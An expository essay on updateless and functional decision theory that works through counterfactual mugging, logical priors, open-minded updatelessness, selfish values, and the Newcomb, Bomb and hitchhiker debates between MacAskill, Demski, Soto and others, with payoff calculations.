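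A poor prior can lead an updateless agent to reject a policy that makes money on average. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and on tails it pays $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. With a fair coin, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45. An agent who assigns heads a prior probability of 95 percent for no good reason values that policy at 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so she refuses. Evidence about the coin can correct her mistake, but only in some versions of the game.

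### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues describe a version in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias from always tails to always heads equally likely. Omega shows the agent some practice flips before the official one. What she should do depends on how Omega makes its prediction when the official flip lands tails.

Suppose Omega considers what she would have done on heads after seeing the same practice flips. If h is the probability of heads given those flips, a policy of paying after them is worth:

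(1 − h) × $100 − h × $10 = $100 − h × $110

This is positive if h is below 10/11, or about 91 percent. After n practice flips with k heads, h is (k + 1) / (n + 2). If she sees eight heads in a row, h is 0.9 and she should pay. After nine in a row, h is 10/11, and paying and refusing are equally good. After ten, h is 11/12 and she should refuse.

Now suppose Omega averages over all the practice flips she might have seen. It works out how likely she is to pay if the official flip lands heads, and on tails it gives her the $100 with that probability. Consider again a run of ten heads. If the official flip lands heads, there is a one-in-six chance that such a run came before it. Paying after this run therefore costs her $10 in a sixth of the heads cases and adds a sixth to her chance of $100 on tails. Before any flips, heads and tails are equally likely, so paying after this run adds:

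0.5 × 1/6 × $100 − 0.5 × 1/6 × $10 = $7.50

The calculation is the same for every other run, with a different fraction in place of 1/6, so she should always pay, even after ten heads, when an ordinary forecaster would give tails a probability of 1/12.

The agent uses the same theory and the same prior in both games. She treats the practice flips as evidence when Omega takes them as given in its prediction, and ignores them when it doesn't. More generally, an updateless agent acts as if she had updated on an observation when her response to it has almost no effect on how well she does after other observations, or on how likely each observation is. This is why Dai's agent at the urn stated ordinary conditional probabilities. A bad prior does limited damage in such cases, because the agent can correct for it as she learns from what she observes.

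### A digit of pi

Omega could replace the coin with a digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays her $100 if it predicts that she would have paid had the digit been even. The agent chooses the digit's position, say the trillionth, before she hears the rules, so Omega can't have picked a digit it knew to be even. Until she calculates the digit, even and odd look equally likely to her, and paying has an expected value of $45, as before. Omega then proves to her that the digit is even.

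When the coin landed heads, she could say it might have landed tails, but the trillionth digit could never have been odd. If she pays, she gives up $10 for the sake of a logically impossible world, which she values only because she once didn't know whether the digit was odd.

It is also unclear how much of her mathematical knowledge she should ignore. If Omega used the second digit of pi after the decimal point, she would have known since school that it is a 4. Paying would look worthwhile only under the beliefs she had before that lesson, but a child who has never heard of pi has no beliefs about its digits. If her prior instead contained all of mathematics, it would give "even" a probability of 1, and she would refuse. UDT doesn't determine whether she should pay until somebody specifies which mathematical facts the prior contains.

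Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) makes paying more expensive by having Omega return every week, forever, with the same offer based on the same coin flip. An updateless agent treats the choice to pay forever as a larger version of the choice to pay once, so she keeps paying. At $10 a week, she has lost $1,000 after a hundred weeks. Demski suspects that many people who paid gladly at first will feel foolish by then, and that those who don't may change their minds if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

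That feeling doesn't show that the policy is wrong, because the policy would have earned her $10,000 over the same hundred weeks if the digit had been odd. But her calculation uses the 50 percent probability she assigned before she learned the digit long ago, and UDT doesn't explain why she should keep acting on that probability for the rest of her life.

### Beliefs from before the agent had time to think

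An agent with limited computing power can't start from a prior that contains all of mathematics, so its first mathematical beliefs are guesses. Demski and colleagues say that the early beliefs of an agent that uses logical induction can be almost anything. If such an agent starts out 60 percent confident that the digit is even, it values paying at $34 and pays, but if it starts at 95 percent, it refuses. If it committed to whichever number came up first, its decisions would be essentially arbitrary.

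Demski and his co-authors want the agent to treat its own calculations as it treats the practice flips, and to act as if it had updated on them whenever that is advantageous. They don't yet know how to achieve this. One difficulty is defining what the agent observes when it thinks, since an hour of calculation may change thousands of the agent's probabilities without bringing in new data. They therefore replace the observation with the full list of the agent's current beliefs, so a policy assigns an action to each possible list.

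But UDT then has to estimate how likely each list is, and the lists are too long for a logical inductor to have probabilities for them. At any time, the inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement that sets out all those probabilities is far longer than any of those statements. Sam Eisenstat has proposed an unpublished variant, Bayesian logical induction, with extra rules for these long statements. Under these rules, the agent's changes of mind again count as updates on observations.

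The agent also has to judge how well it would do if it responded to a given list of beliefs with a given action. The 2025 paper conjectures that two more conditions would help:

- The agent's expectations add up, so that what it expects from A and B together is what it expects from A plus what it expects from B.
- To the extent that the agent believes a claim about all numbers, it believes the same claim about each particular number, even when the resulting statement is very large. The researcher Martín Soto suggested this condition.

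Demski and colleagues hope that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 run on limited computation and support a theorem about self-trust, but they have no proof. Demski and Soto built an earlier version of UDT on logical induction, which Demski and colleagues call not very good, and it didn't lead to such a theorem. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes another design, which was updateless about which logical theory the agent was in but not about the results of computations.

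### Lizard World

Even an agent with unlimited computing power faces a difficulty, because the broad prior that it needs for learning can prevent an updateless agent from acting on what it learns. Demski imagines a planet of lizards who value updating for its own sake. They richly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would. Let p be the agent's prior probability of ending up there instead of on Earth, and R the lizards' reward. If she meets Omega on Earth, her policies are worth:

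Paying Omega: (1 − p) × $45

Refusing: p × R

If p is one-half, she refuses whenever R is above $45. If p is one in a million, she refuses once R is above about $45 million. She still refuses Omega even if she spends her whole life on Earth and never sees a lizard, because she never updates on being there. The same thing happened with No-mega, the imaginary predictor that rewards people who refuse Omega. A prior broad enough to let her learn about almost any world will include many such worlds, and the incentives in them may determine what she does in this one.

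Demski considers a requirement called Eventual Learning, under which the agent acts on beliefs that lag behind her current ones but keep moving forward. Suppose the lag is a year. If Omega returns each week about the same coin flip, she pays for 52 weeks, losing $520 in total, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, she keeps paying, because her year-old beliefs never include the latest toss. Once she has lived on Earth long enough, the lizards no longer influence her.

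An agent who satisfies Eventual Learning loses reflective consistency. Paying every week is the better policy by her original prior, but she can foresee that she will stop after a year, so she has a reason to bind herself at the start. Demski attributes this objection to an imaginary critic, who adds that UDT departs from what looks best on Earth only for a good reason, which Eventual Learning makes the agent ignore.

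Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is only as good as the prior. Suppose we want to build a machine that uses UDT with humanity's prior, and have narrowed that prior down to two candidates. One is so bad that even a machine that gave each a 50 percent weight would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the other. We would want the machine to find out which candidate is right and act on that one. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

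This is a good argument against freezing an agent's initial beliefs, but it doesn't establish how fast the agent should stop relying on them, and Demski doesn't insist on Eventual Learning. He also considers letting the hypotheses in the prior bargain over the policy, so that a world like the lizards', which requires sacrifices from all the others, might get little. But in a single counterfactual mugging, the tails world has nothing to offer the heads world in return for the heads world's $10, so it is unclear why the two would make a deal.

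### Committing early or learning more

The lizards are an extreme case of the general trade-off discussed in Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). In Chicken, a driver who responds to what the other does can be bullied into swerving, but one who ignores it risks a crash. Every fact an agent lets her actions depend on can likewise help her in some situations and weaken her in others. She has to decide which facts to use while she still knows little, and agents who start with different beliefs will decide differently.

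Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because she can learn anything and then respond as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to choose which information her later actions will depend on, and may choose badly. The agent can't solve this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned.

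A reader suggested that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays if Omega tosses a coin and refuses if Omega uses a digit of pi. She never has a reason to avoid thinking, which would make commitment races much less severe. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between calculating and observing, and he points out that other agents might still try to gain by committing before they have thought. The proposal also isn't reflectively consistent, because an agent who hears of the pi game before she knows the digit would pay up to $45 to commit herself to paying Omega. The reader prefers this loss to the problems that come from being updateless about logic.

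Soto also asks which kind of agent would last longer. He compares an updateless agent to a gambler who maximises her expected wealth by betting everything on her estimate of the odds. Her expected wealth can be high even though she will probably go broke, while more cautious gamblers survive. But an agent that always adapts to others may lose most of what it has to those who exploit it, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

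### Possibilities the agent never thought of

A prior may also leave something out altogether. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study this with a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor. A normal predictor foresees her policy and responds in the way that is best for him. A crazy one dares whatever she does. Her payoffs are:

| | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
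|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 |

If Alice assigns probability c to the crazy type, always daring is worth −10c. She should therefore plan to swerve if c is above one-tenth.

Suppose it has never occurred to her that a predictor might be crazy. She adopts the policy of always daring, since she expects the predictor to foresee it and swerve. He dares instead, and she thinks of the crazy type for the first time. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to her plan, while an open-minded one asks what probability she *should* have given the crazy type at the start, if she had thought of it, and follows the policy that is best under this revised prior.

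An open-minded Alice adds the possibility that the predictor is crazy, which his move brought to mind, but she doesn't update on the move as evidence for it. If she decides that she should have given this possibility 50 percent, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she decides on 5 percent, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and accepts the risk of a crash.

The normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. He can foresee that if he dares, she will think of the crazy type and swerve, so he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever a revision would let somebody exploit her this way, but then she would crash into a predictor who really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be optimal by the revised prior and also always resist this kind of exploitation. They choose optimality because they think the alternative gives too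 much weight to avoiding exploitation.

The prior could include a catch-all hypothesis that none of the specific possibilities is right. This could prevent some rash commitments, according to a reply to a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness*. But when Alice does think of the crazy predictor, she still has to decide whether to judge her plan by her old beliefs or her revised ones.

She also needs a way to choose the revised numbers. A popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. Someone who thought rain twice as likely as sunshine would still think so after realising that it might snow. Critics answer that discovering a new possibility can be a reason to change those ratios. For example, the chance of snow could make rain more likely relative to sunshine. In a comment on Demski's post, one of the people who first formulated open-minded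 updatelessness says that an agent might also revise its prior after philosophical reflection on how to set priors.

Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions holds: open-mindedness takes more computing power, the agent fears acquiring beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others respond better to a closed-minded agent. The third can easily hold in Chicken, since a fixed policy may be easier for an opponent to simulate and so more effective as a commitment. Whether open-minded updatelessness is reflectively consistent therefore depends on whom the agent expects to meet.

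### Wanting the money for yourself

Even a perfect prior would not help an agent with indexical values, which are goals that refer to "me", "here" or "now". In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists these values first among the open problems because they are not reflectively consistent.

The discussion under Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* contains a simple example, to which we can attach sums of money. Somebody is about to copy a selfish woman. One copy will then choose between $100 for herself and $200 for the other copy. Before the copying, the woman thinks she is equally likely to find herself as either copy, so the two possible choices are worth:

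Chooser keeps $100: 0.5 × $100 = $50

Chooser gives the other copy $200: 0.5 × $200 = $100

Before the copies exist, the woman wants the chooser to give the money away, and she would pay up to $50 for a device that forced her to. Once the copies exist, the chooser knows which one she is. She compares $100 for herself with nothing, and keeps the $100. The earlier woman and the chooser agree about who gets how much under each choice, but for the chooser, "me" refers to only one of the two copies.

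UDT avoids the conflict by using a utility function over whole histories of the world, with no one in them marked as "me". If that function gives both copies equal weight, the chooser hands over the $200. The function could also favour one copy, but only by a description fixed in advance, such as "the copy who wakes in the red room". But a selfish woman about to be copied has no reason to favour the red room. Dai thinks UDT only assumes the problem away, because people do seem to have indexical values.

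He compares three ways to build a selfish agent. It could value only its own perceptions. It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of itself. Or it could start out caring about everybody and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Only the agent with the fixed utility function is reflectively consistent. The other two refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and would want to change themselves.

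Nobody is born with a detailed self-description in her brain, so people can't have started out as the reflectively consistent kind. One reader replied that a brain needs no description because it could point to the person it belongs to, as an address in a computer's memory refers to whatever is stored there. That might explain how people come to be selfish, but the copies would still conflict, because after the copying each woman's pointer picks out herself.

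Dai thinks the agent whose concern narrows with each observation would freeze its current values if it could rewrite itself. A person might instead decide the narrowing was a mistake and try to undo it. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Or she might keep her inconsistent way of deciding because she doesn't want to think in too alien a way. Dai doesn't know which she should do, and suggests that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

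## Is approving of itself a reason to think a decision theory correct?

CDT, EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) each come out best by their own standard for evaluating choices. In the comments on the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Demski argues that FDT still has an advantage. Causal and evidential agents who could choose how to make their later decisions would often pick FDT over their own theories, he writes, while a functional agent would keep hers. (Strictly, a causal agent would like son-of-CDT even better, but she would give up CDT either way.)

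That doesn't yet tell us which theory is correct. To get there, we need further premises, such as these:

1. The correct decision theory would not advise an agent to abandon it.
2. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to perform that act when the time comes.
3. The correct decision theory is the one whose followers end up best off, and followers of FDT end up better off than followers of CDT or EDT.

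Son-of-CDT also approves of itself, and so does the rule of always picking the alphabetically first option. The premise about abandonment can therefore rule theories out, but it can't show which of the remaining ones is correct.

### Could a correct theory advise you to abandon it?

Suppose a billionaire offers $1,000,000 to anyone who takes a pill that makes them believe 7 × 8 is 54. Taking the pill may be a good idea, but 7 × 8 is still 56. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit made a similar point about theories of rationality and morality. He called a theory self-effacing if it tells people to believe some other theory, and he argued that this doesn't make it false.

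MacAskill gives an example from ethics. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Someone who comes to believe this may start treating people as means to an end, which puts them off, and so do less good than before. By the utilitarian standard, it would have been better if she had never heard of the theory, but this doesn't show that anything other than wellbeing matters.

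He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the method a person uses to choose. In chess, whoever delivers checkmate wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She does better with rules like "don't bring your queen out too early". A causal theorist can say that CDT is meant only as a criterion. If an agent can profit by installing another procedure before a predictor examines her, CDT correctly recommends installing it.

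These comparisons are imperfect. The utilitarian does harm because she applies her theory clumsily, whereas the causal machine that rewrote itself at noon applied CDT without a mistake. The billionaire's reward has nothing to do with arithmetic, but the second predictor rewarded the machine for how it would choose, which is what a decision theory is about. Demski thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best acts. If that is right, a theory that approves of an act but disapproves of every procedure that would lead to it contains a mistake.

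But causal theorists can deny that the levels have to match. Burgess, Joyce and Schwarz all accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Schwarz adds that representation theorems also support standard decision theories, by deriving the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on preference. He asks which of CDT's constraints a functional theorist rejects.

The premise also gives no reason to reject CDT unless the agent expects a predictor who responds to how she decides. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a real predictor could instead use statistical patterns in facts such as people's ages and course grades. Suppose such a predictor is right 60 percent of the time. By an evidential agent's calculation, one-boxing is worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $1,001,000 = $401,000,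 so she takes one box, while a causal agent still takes two. But the causal agent has no reason to give up CDT, because resolving beforehand to take one box would not change her age or grades, and so would not change the prediction.

Neal thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious too, and a participant couldn't tell whether she was the real one. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either, and cares only about how much the real participant gets. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If she is real, two-boxing gains an extra $1,000. The expected payoff from one-boxing is therefore higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

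If Neal is right, CDT gives good advice at both extremes. But the argument fails for a simulated participant who cares only about herself, since she gains nothing by filling someone else's box. There are also predictors between the two extremes. For example, a predictor who interviewed participants about their plans might notice a sincere change of theory, and a causal agent who expected such an interview would have a reason to make that change.

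### Reasons to bind yourself and reasons to act

In Parfit's hitchhiker, everyone agrees that the woman in the desert should bind herself to pay the driver if she can. This may seem to imply that she should pay even if she found no way to bind herself, because there seems to be no reason to spend money on a device that forces her to pay if she could simply pay without it.

Having a good reason to make yourself do something later does not always give you a reason to do it. Suppose someone pays you $1,000 to swallow a pill that will make you walk into a freezing lake tomorrow. You might reasonably accept. If you find out tomorrow that the pill was a dud and the money is yours to keep, you have no reason to walk into the lake. FDT gives the same result, because the payment depended on your swallowing the pill, not on what your decision function outputs tomorrow.

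The hitchhiker's case is different because her rescue depended on the driver's prediction that she would pay. A defender can therefore limit the principle to cases where the benefit depends on whether the agent would perform the act. But the main objection, that the benefit is in the past, still applies. Binding herself in the desert would get her a ride, but paying once she is in the city gets her nothing. As Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, she controls only her present choice.

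Yudkowsky and Soares defend the principle by appeal to utility, not on its own. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they write that the argument from utility gives the argument about precommitment its "teeth". They would see nothing wrong with people binding themselves if people had to do so to get more of what they want. On this view, the hitchhiker should pay because people who pay do better, so the argument about precommitment depends on the claim that FDT's followers end up better off.

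Spohn tries to reach the same verdicts by causal reasoning alone. In his treatment of Kavka's toxin puzzle, the agent decides before midnight to drink, and her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. For Spohn, being decided includes intending to keep to the decision and refusing to reconsider it, so at noon she drinks without further thought and never has to find a new reason.

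He compares the agent's decision in Newcomb's problem to a desire to smoke that itself causes cancer, by some route that doesn't involve smoking. A rational person would try not to have such a desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

Spohn compares the early commitment his account requires to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most of us held before anyone asked. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. This is a serious problem for Spohn, because an agent who can still reconsider in front of the boxes can ask what she would gain by leaving the $1,000. If she can't reconsider, she has nothing left to decide, and his account describes the kind of person it is good to have been.

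### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis's 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" takes its title from the question one-boxers ask two-boxers, who usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000. Gibbard and Harper had already given the standard answer in 1978, which is that if a good predictor rewards people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. In a 2009 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 31 percent favoured two boxes, 21 percent favoured one, and 47 percent gave some other answer.

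Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 and accepted this reply for decades, but he came to find it self-pitying. He now thinks "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality".

Yudkowsky and Soares respond more carefully, granting that a situation can reward a bad theory. If a predictor pays people for choosing alphabetically, alphabetical choosers will get rich, but we can dismiss their success because we know they do badly nearly everywhere else. To dismiss one-boxers' success in the same way, we would need independent evidence that they choose badly. Calling them irrational because they one-box assumes what the causal theorist is trying to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, because the payout doesn't depend on how a person reasons.

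This answers the charge that Newcomb's problem is rigged. It doesn't show that the richest agents are the most rational, and there are several ways to measure who is richest. MacAskill finds that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes count what an agent would earn over her life, sometimes the average over many repetitions of one problem, and sometimes what she would get in situations she isn't in. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) makes the same complaint about the field as a whole. It quotes authors on both sides who claim that a theory gets a case right without saying how they measure performance.

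Sjölander's own measure of a decision theory is how well a population would do if someone made everyone in it follow that theory, for instance by teaching it. He proposes a new theory, personal decision theory, and shows that it is the best by this measure under certain assumptions.

In Newcomb's problem, which choice is better to teach depends on when the teaching happens. If a school teaches one-boxing before the predictor examines its pupils, they average $990,000, and if it teaches two-boxing, they average $11,000. But if an unexpected teacher arrives after the predictor has filled the boxes, each pupil she persuades to take both leaves with $1,000 more than he would have otherwise. One-boxers can cite the first comparison and two-boxers the second, but neither shows which comparison a theory of rational choice should use.

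Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to what we would want for people we love. They say it would be good news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and strange to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse. MacAskill answers that his preference would depend on the facts. If long-dead predictors had left her some boxes and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT, because she would then take the extra money.

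The appeal to riches can also count against FDT. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and who bases her predictions on nationality. She doesn't run anything like the agent's decision function, so on the most natural reading of FDT, the correlation is like the one in the smoking lesion case and the agent should take both boxes. But if one-boxers were right because they end up rich, it shouldn't matter how the predictor makes her forecasts.

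Demski replies that it isn't clear we should want to one-box against such weak methods. One of Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem helps to explain why: nothing the participant knows should change how accurate she thinks the prediction is, given her choice. A Scot who knows that the predictor bases the prediction on nationality already knows that her box is full, so even an evidential agent would take both boxes. MacAskill's case is a problem for FDT only if the participant doesn't know how the predictor works.

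An agent can also do better by caring about different things. In Schwarz's version of the twin's dilemma, two prisoners serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, and so wants a low total. If the other prisoner stays silent, staying silent too makes the total two years instead of ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse, so two agents who follow CDT and have these values can cooperate without changing their theory. Schwarz thinks evolution may have produced cooperative people in this way. If so, their success doesn't favour FDT over CDT.

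### A measure based on the prior

Demski gives a more exact version of the claim that FDT's followers do better, but for updateless decision theory (UDT), which he considers a clearer example of the same approach. UDT gets the most utility in the sense that its policy has the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior.

MacAskill objects that this would have us ignore what we learn. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found you preferred hummus. Avocado is the better choice by your prior, but you should obviously eat the hummus.

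Demski answers that you use the prior to rank policies, and a policy can respond to what you learn. Suppose you began 60 percent confident that you prefer avocado to hummus, and a sandwich is worth 1 if it is the kind you prefer and 0 otherwise. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6, always choosing hummus 0.4, and choosing whichever you turn out to prefer 1. The best policy according to the prior is therefore one on which you eat the hummus once you know you prefer it. Ranking policies by the prior departs from ordinary updating only in cases such as transparent Newcomb.

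### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case of this kind. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, but she must pay $100 to take it. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent, then put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right and left the box empty if the prediction was Left. The predictor made a mistake only once in 10²⁴ cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right and that the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that she will never meet another predictor.

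Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. To see what a functional agent does, suppose that the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left, and that dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Her two policies for what to do on seeing the bomb then lose, on average:

Taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁸

Taking Right: $100

If she is disposed to take Left, the predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she takes it safely and pays nothing. FDT therefore recommends Left even though she can see the bomb, unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

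MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this requirement, an agent who is certain what each option would bring should take the one with the highest utility. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility, because nothing is uncertain. He considers FDT's advice here much worse than the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

Demski replies that, as the problem is described, someone who would take Left almost never sees a bomb. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do over that whole process. If the bomb were in the box but no predictor had put it there, FDT would recommend Right. A functional agent treats these two situations as different problems, although a causal agent would make the same calculation in both.

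He compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet with excellent odds and then says the bet was irrational. The comparison is incomplete because the agent can still take the other box, whereas the gambler can't take back his bet. A closer parallel would be a casino that lets gamblers cancel losing bets but admits only those it expects not to cancel. A gambler who sees that he has lost would save money by cancelling, but if he were the kind of person who cancels, he probably wouldn't have been admitted. Causal and functional theorists agree on both facts but disagree about which should guide him now.

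*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) starts its defence of FDT by assuming that the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice depend on the same decision procedure. It argues that one-boxing must then be the answer to Newcomb's problem. In Bomb, however, an agent who takes Left is in the one case in 10²⁴ where the forecast did not match the choice. The shared dependence explains why she was unlikely to be in that case, but it doesn't help her once she is in it.

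A reader of MacAskill's post points out that UDT's verdict depends on what the simulated agent saw. Suppose she saw an empty Left box. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb. The predictor sees the simulated agent take the empty box and almost always leaves the real one empty. In the one case in 10²⁴ where the predictor is wrong, the real agent sees the bomb, takes Right and pays $100. This policy loses only $10⁻²² on average, less than the expected loss from always taking Left, so under UDT an agent who sees the bomb should take Right, as MacAskill says.

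If the simulated agent did see a bomb, the real one might wonder whether she is the simulation. A selfish agent could take Right, reasoning that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she isn't, taking Left will kill her. UDT can't represent this reasoning because it has no place for values that refer to "me". Another reader replies that before she opened her eyes, even she would have wanted to bind herself to taking Left. She can answer that she never did so, which leads back to the dispute about binding.

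It also matters how firmly she believed the story before she saw the bomb. Suppose she gave a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor is a fraud who leaves everyone a bomb and the same note. If she is someone who takes Left, seeing the bomb should make her practically certain of the fraud, because an honest predictor would almost never have put it there. Yet by her prior, the possibility of fraud adds only 10⁻⁹ × $1,000,000, or a tenth of a cent, to the expected cost of taking Left. An updateless agent therefore takes Left while practically certain that the predictor is a fraud and that the bomb will kill her. This strengthens MacAskill's objection, since she no longer thinks the bomb is there because of a freak error. But she would take Right if her prior for fraud were above one in ten thousand, and most real people would be at least that suspicious.

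### Judging acts and agents separately

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT without accepting its advice in Bomb. His proposal, global CDT, applies the causal standard separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is a cooperator, for example because other people can recognize cooperators and will offer them more chances to cooperate. Similarly, the hitchhiker should be someone who pays, but paying is the wrong act. MacAskill sees no contradiction in a rational disposition leading to an irrational act, because global CDT evaluates the two separately.

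Demski answers that we can also evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input. If we could set the output of the agent's algorithm for the scene in Bomb, we would set it to Left, because the predictor ran the same algorithm. So Left is also best in one sense under global CDT. MacAskill can accept this and say that the agent in front of the boxes is choosing an act, not an algorithm's output.

His view is coherent, but it implies that the hitchhiker should have a disposition that will lead her to act irrationally. Meacham's cohesive decision theory avoids this conflict by judging an act by whether the best policy includes it. But Meacham then has to call some acts rational even though they leave the agent worse off than an available alternative would, such as paying once the hitchhiker has reached the city.

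Some of this disagreement is about the word "rational". Both sides agree about what the hitchhiker gains by being someone who pays and what paying costs her once she reaches the city, yet they could still disagree about whether to call the payment rational. But she also has to decide whether to hand over the money, and the choice of label doesn't settle that.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes keeping FDT's recommendations but explaining them differently. An agent who follows through on a policy after its benefit has passed is doing something like cooperating with her past self, which is a consideration separate from decision theory. This makes the hitchhiker's payment easier to understand, since people often keep promises that no longer benefit them. It works less well for counterfactual mugging, where the agent first hears of the game after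 the coin has landed, so her past self made no plan for her to honour. She can only ask what her past self *would* have wanted, and someone who doesn't care about that still has no reason to pay.
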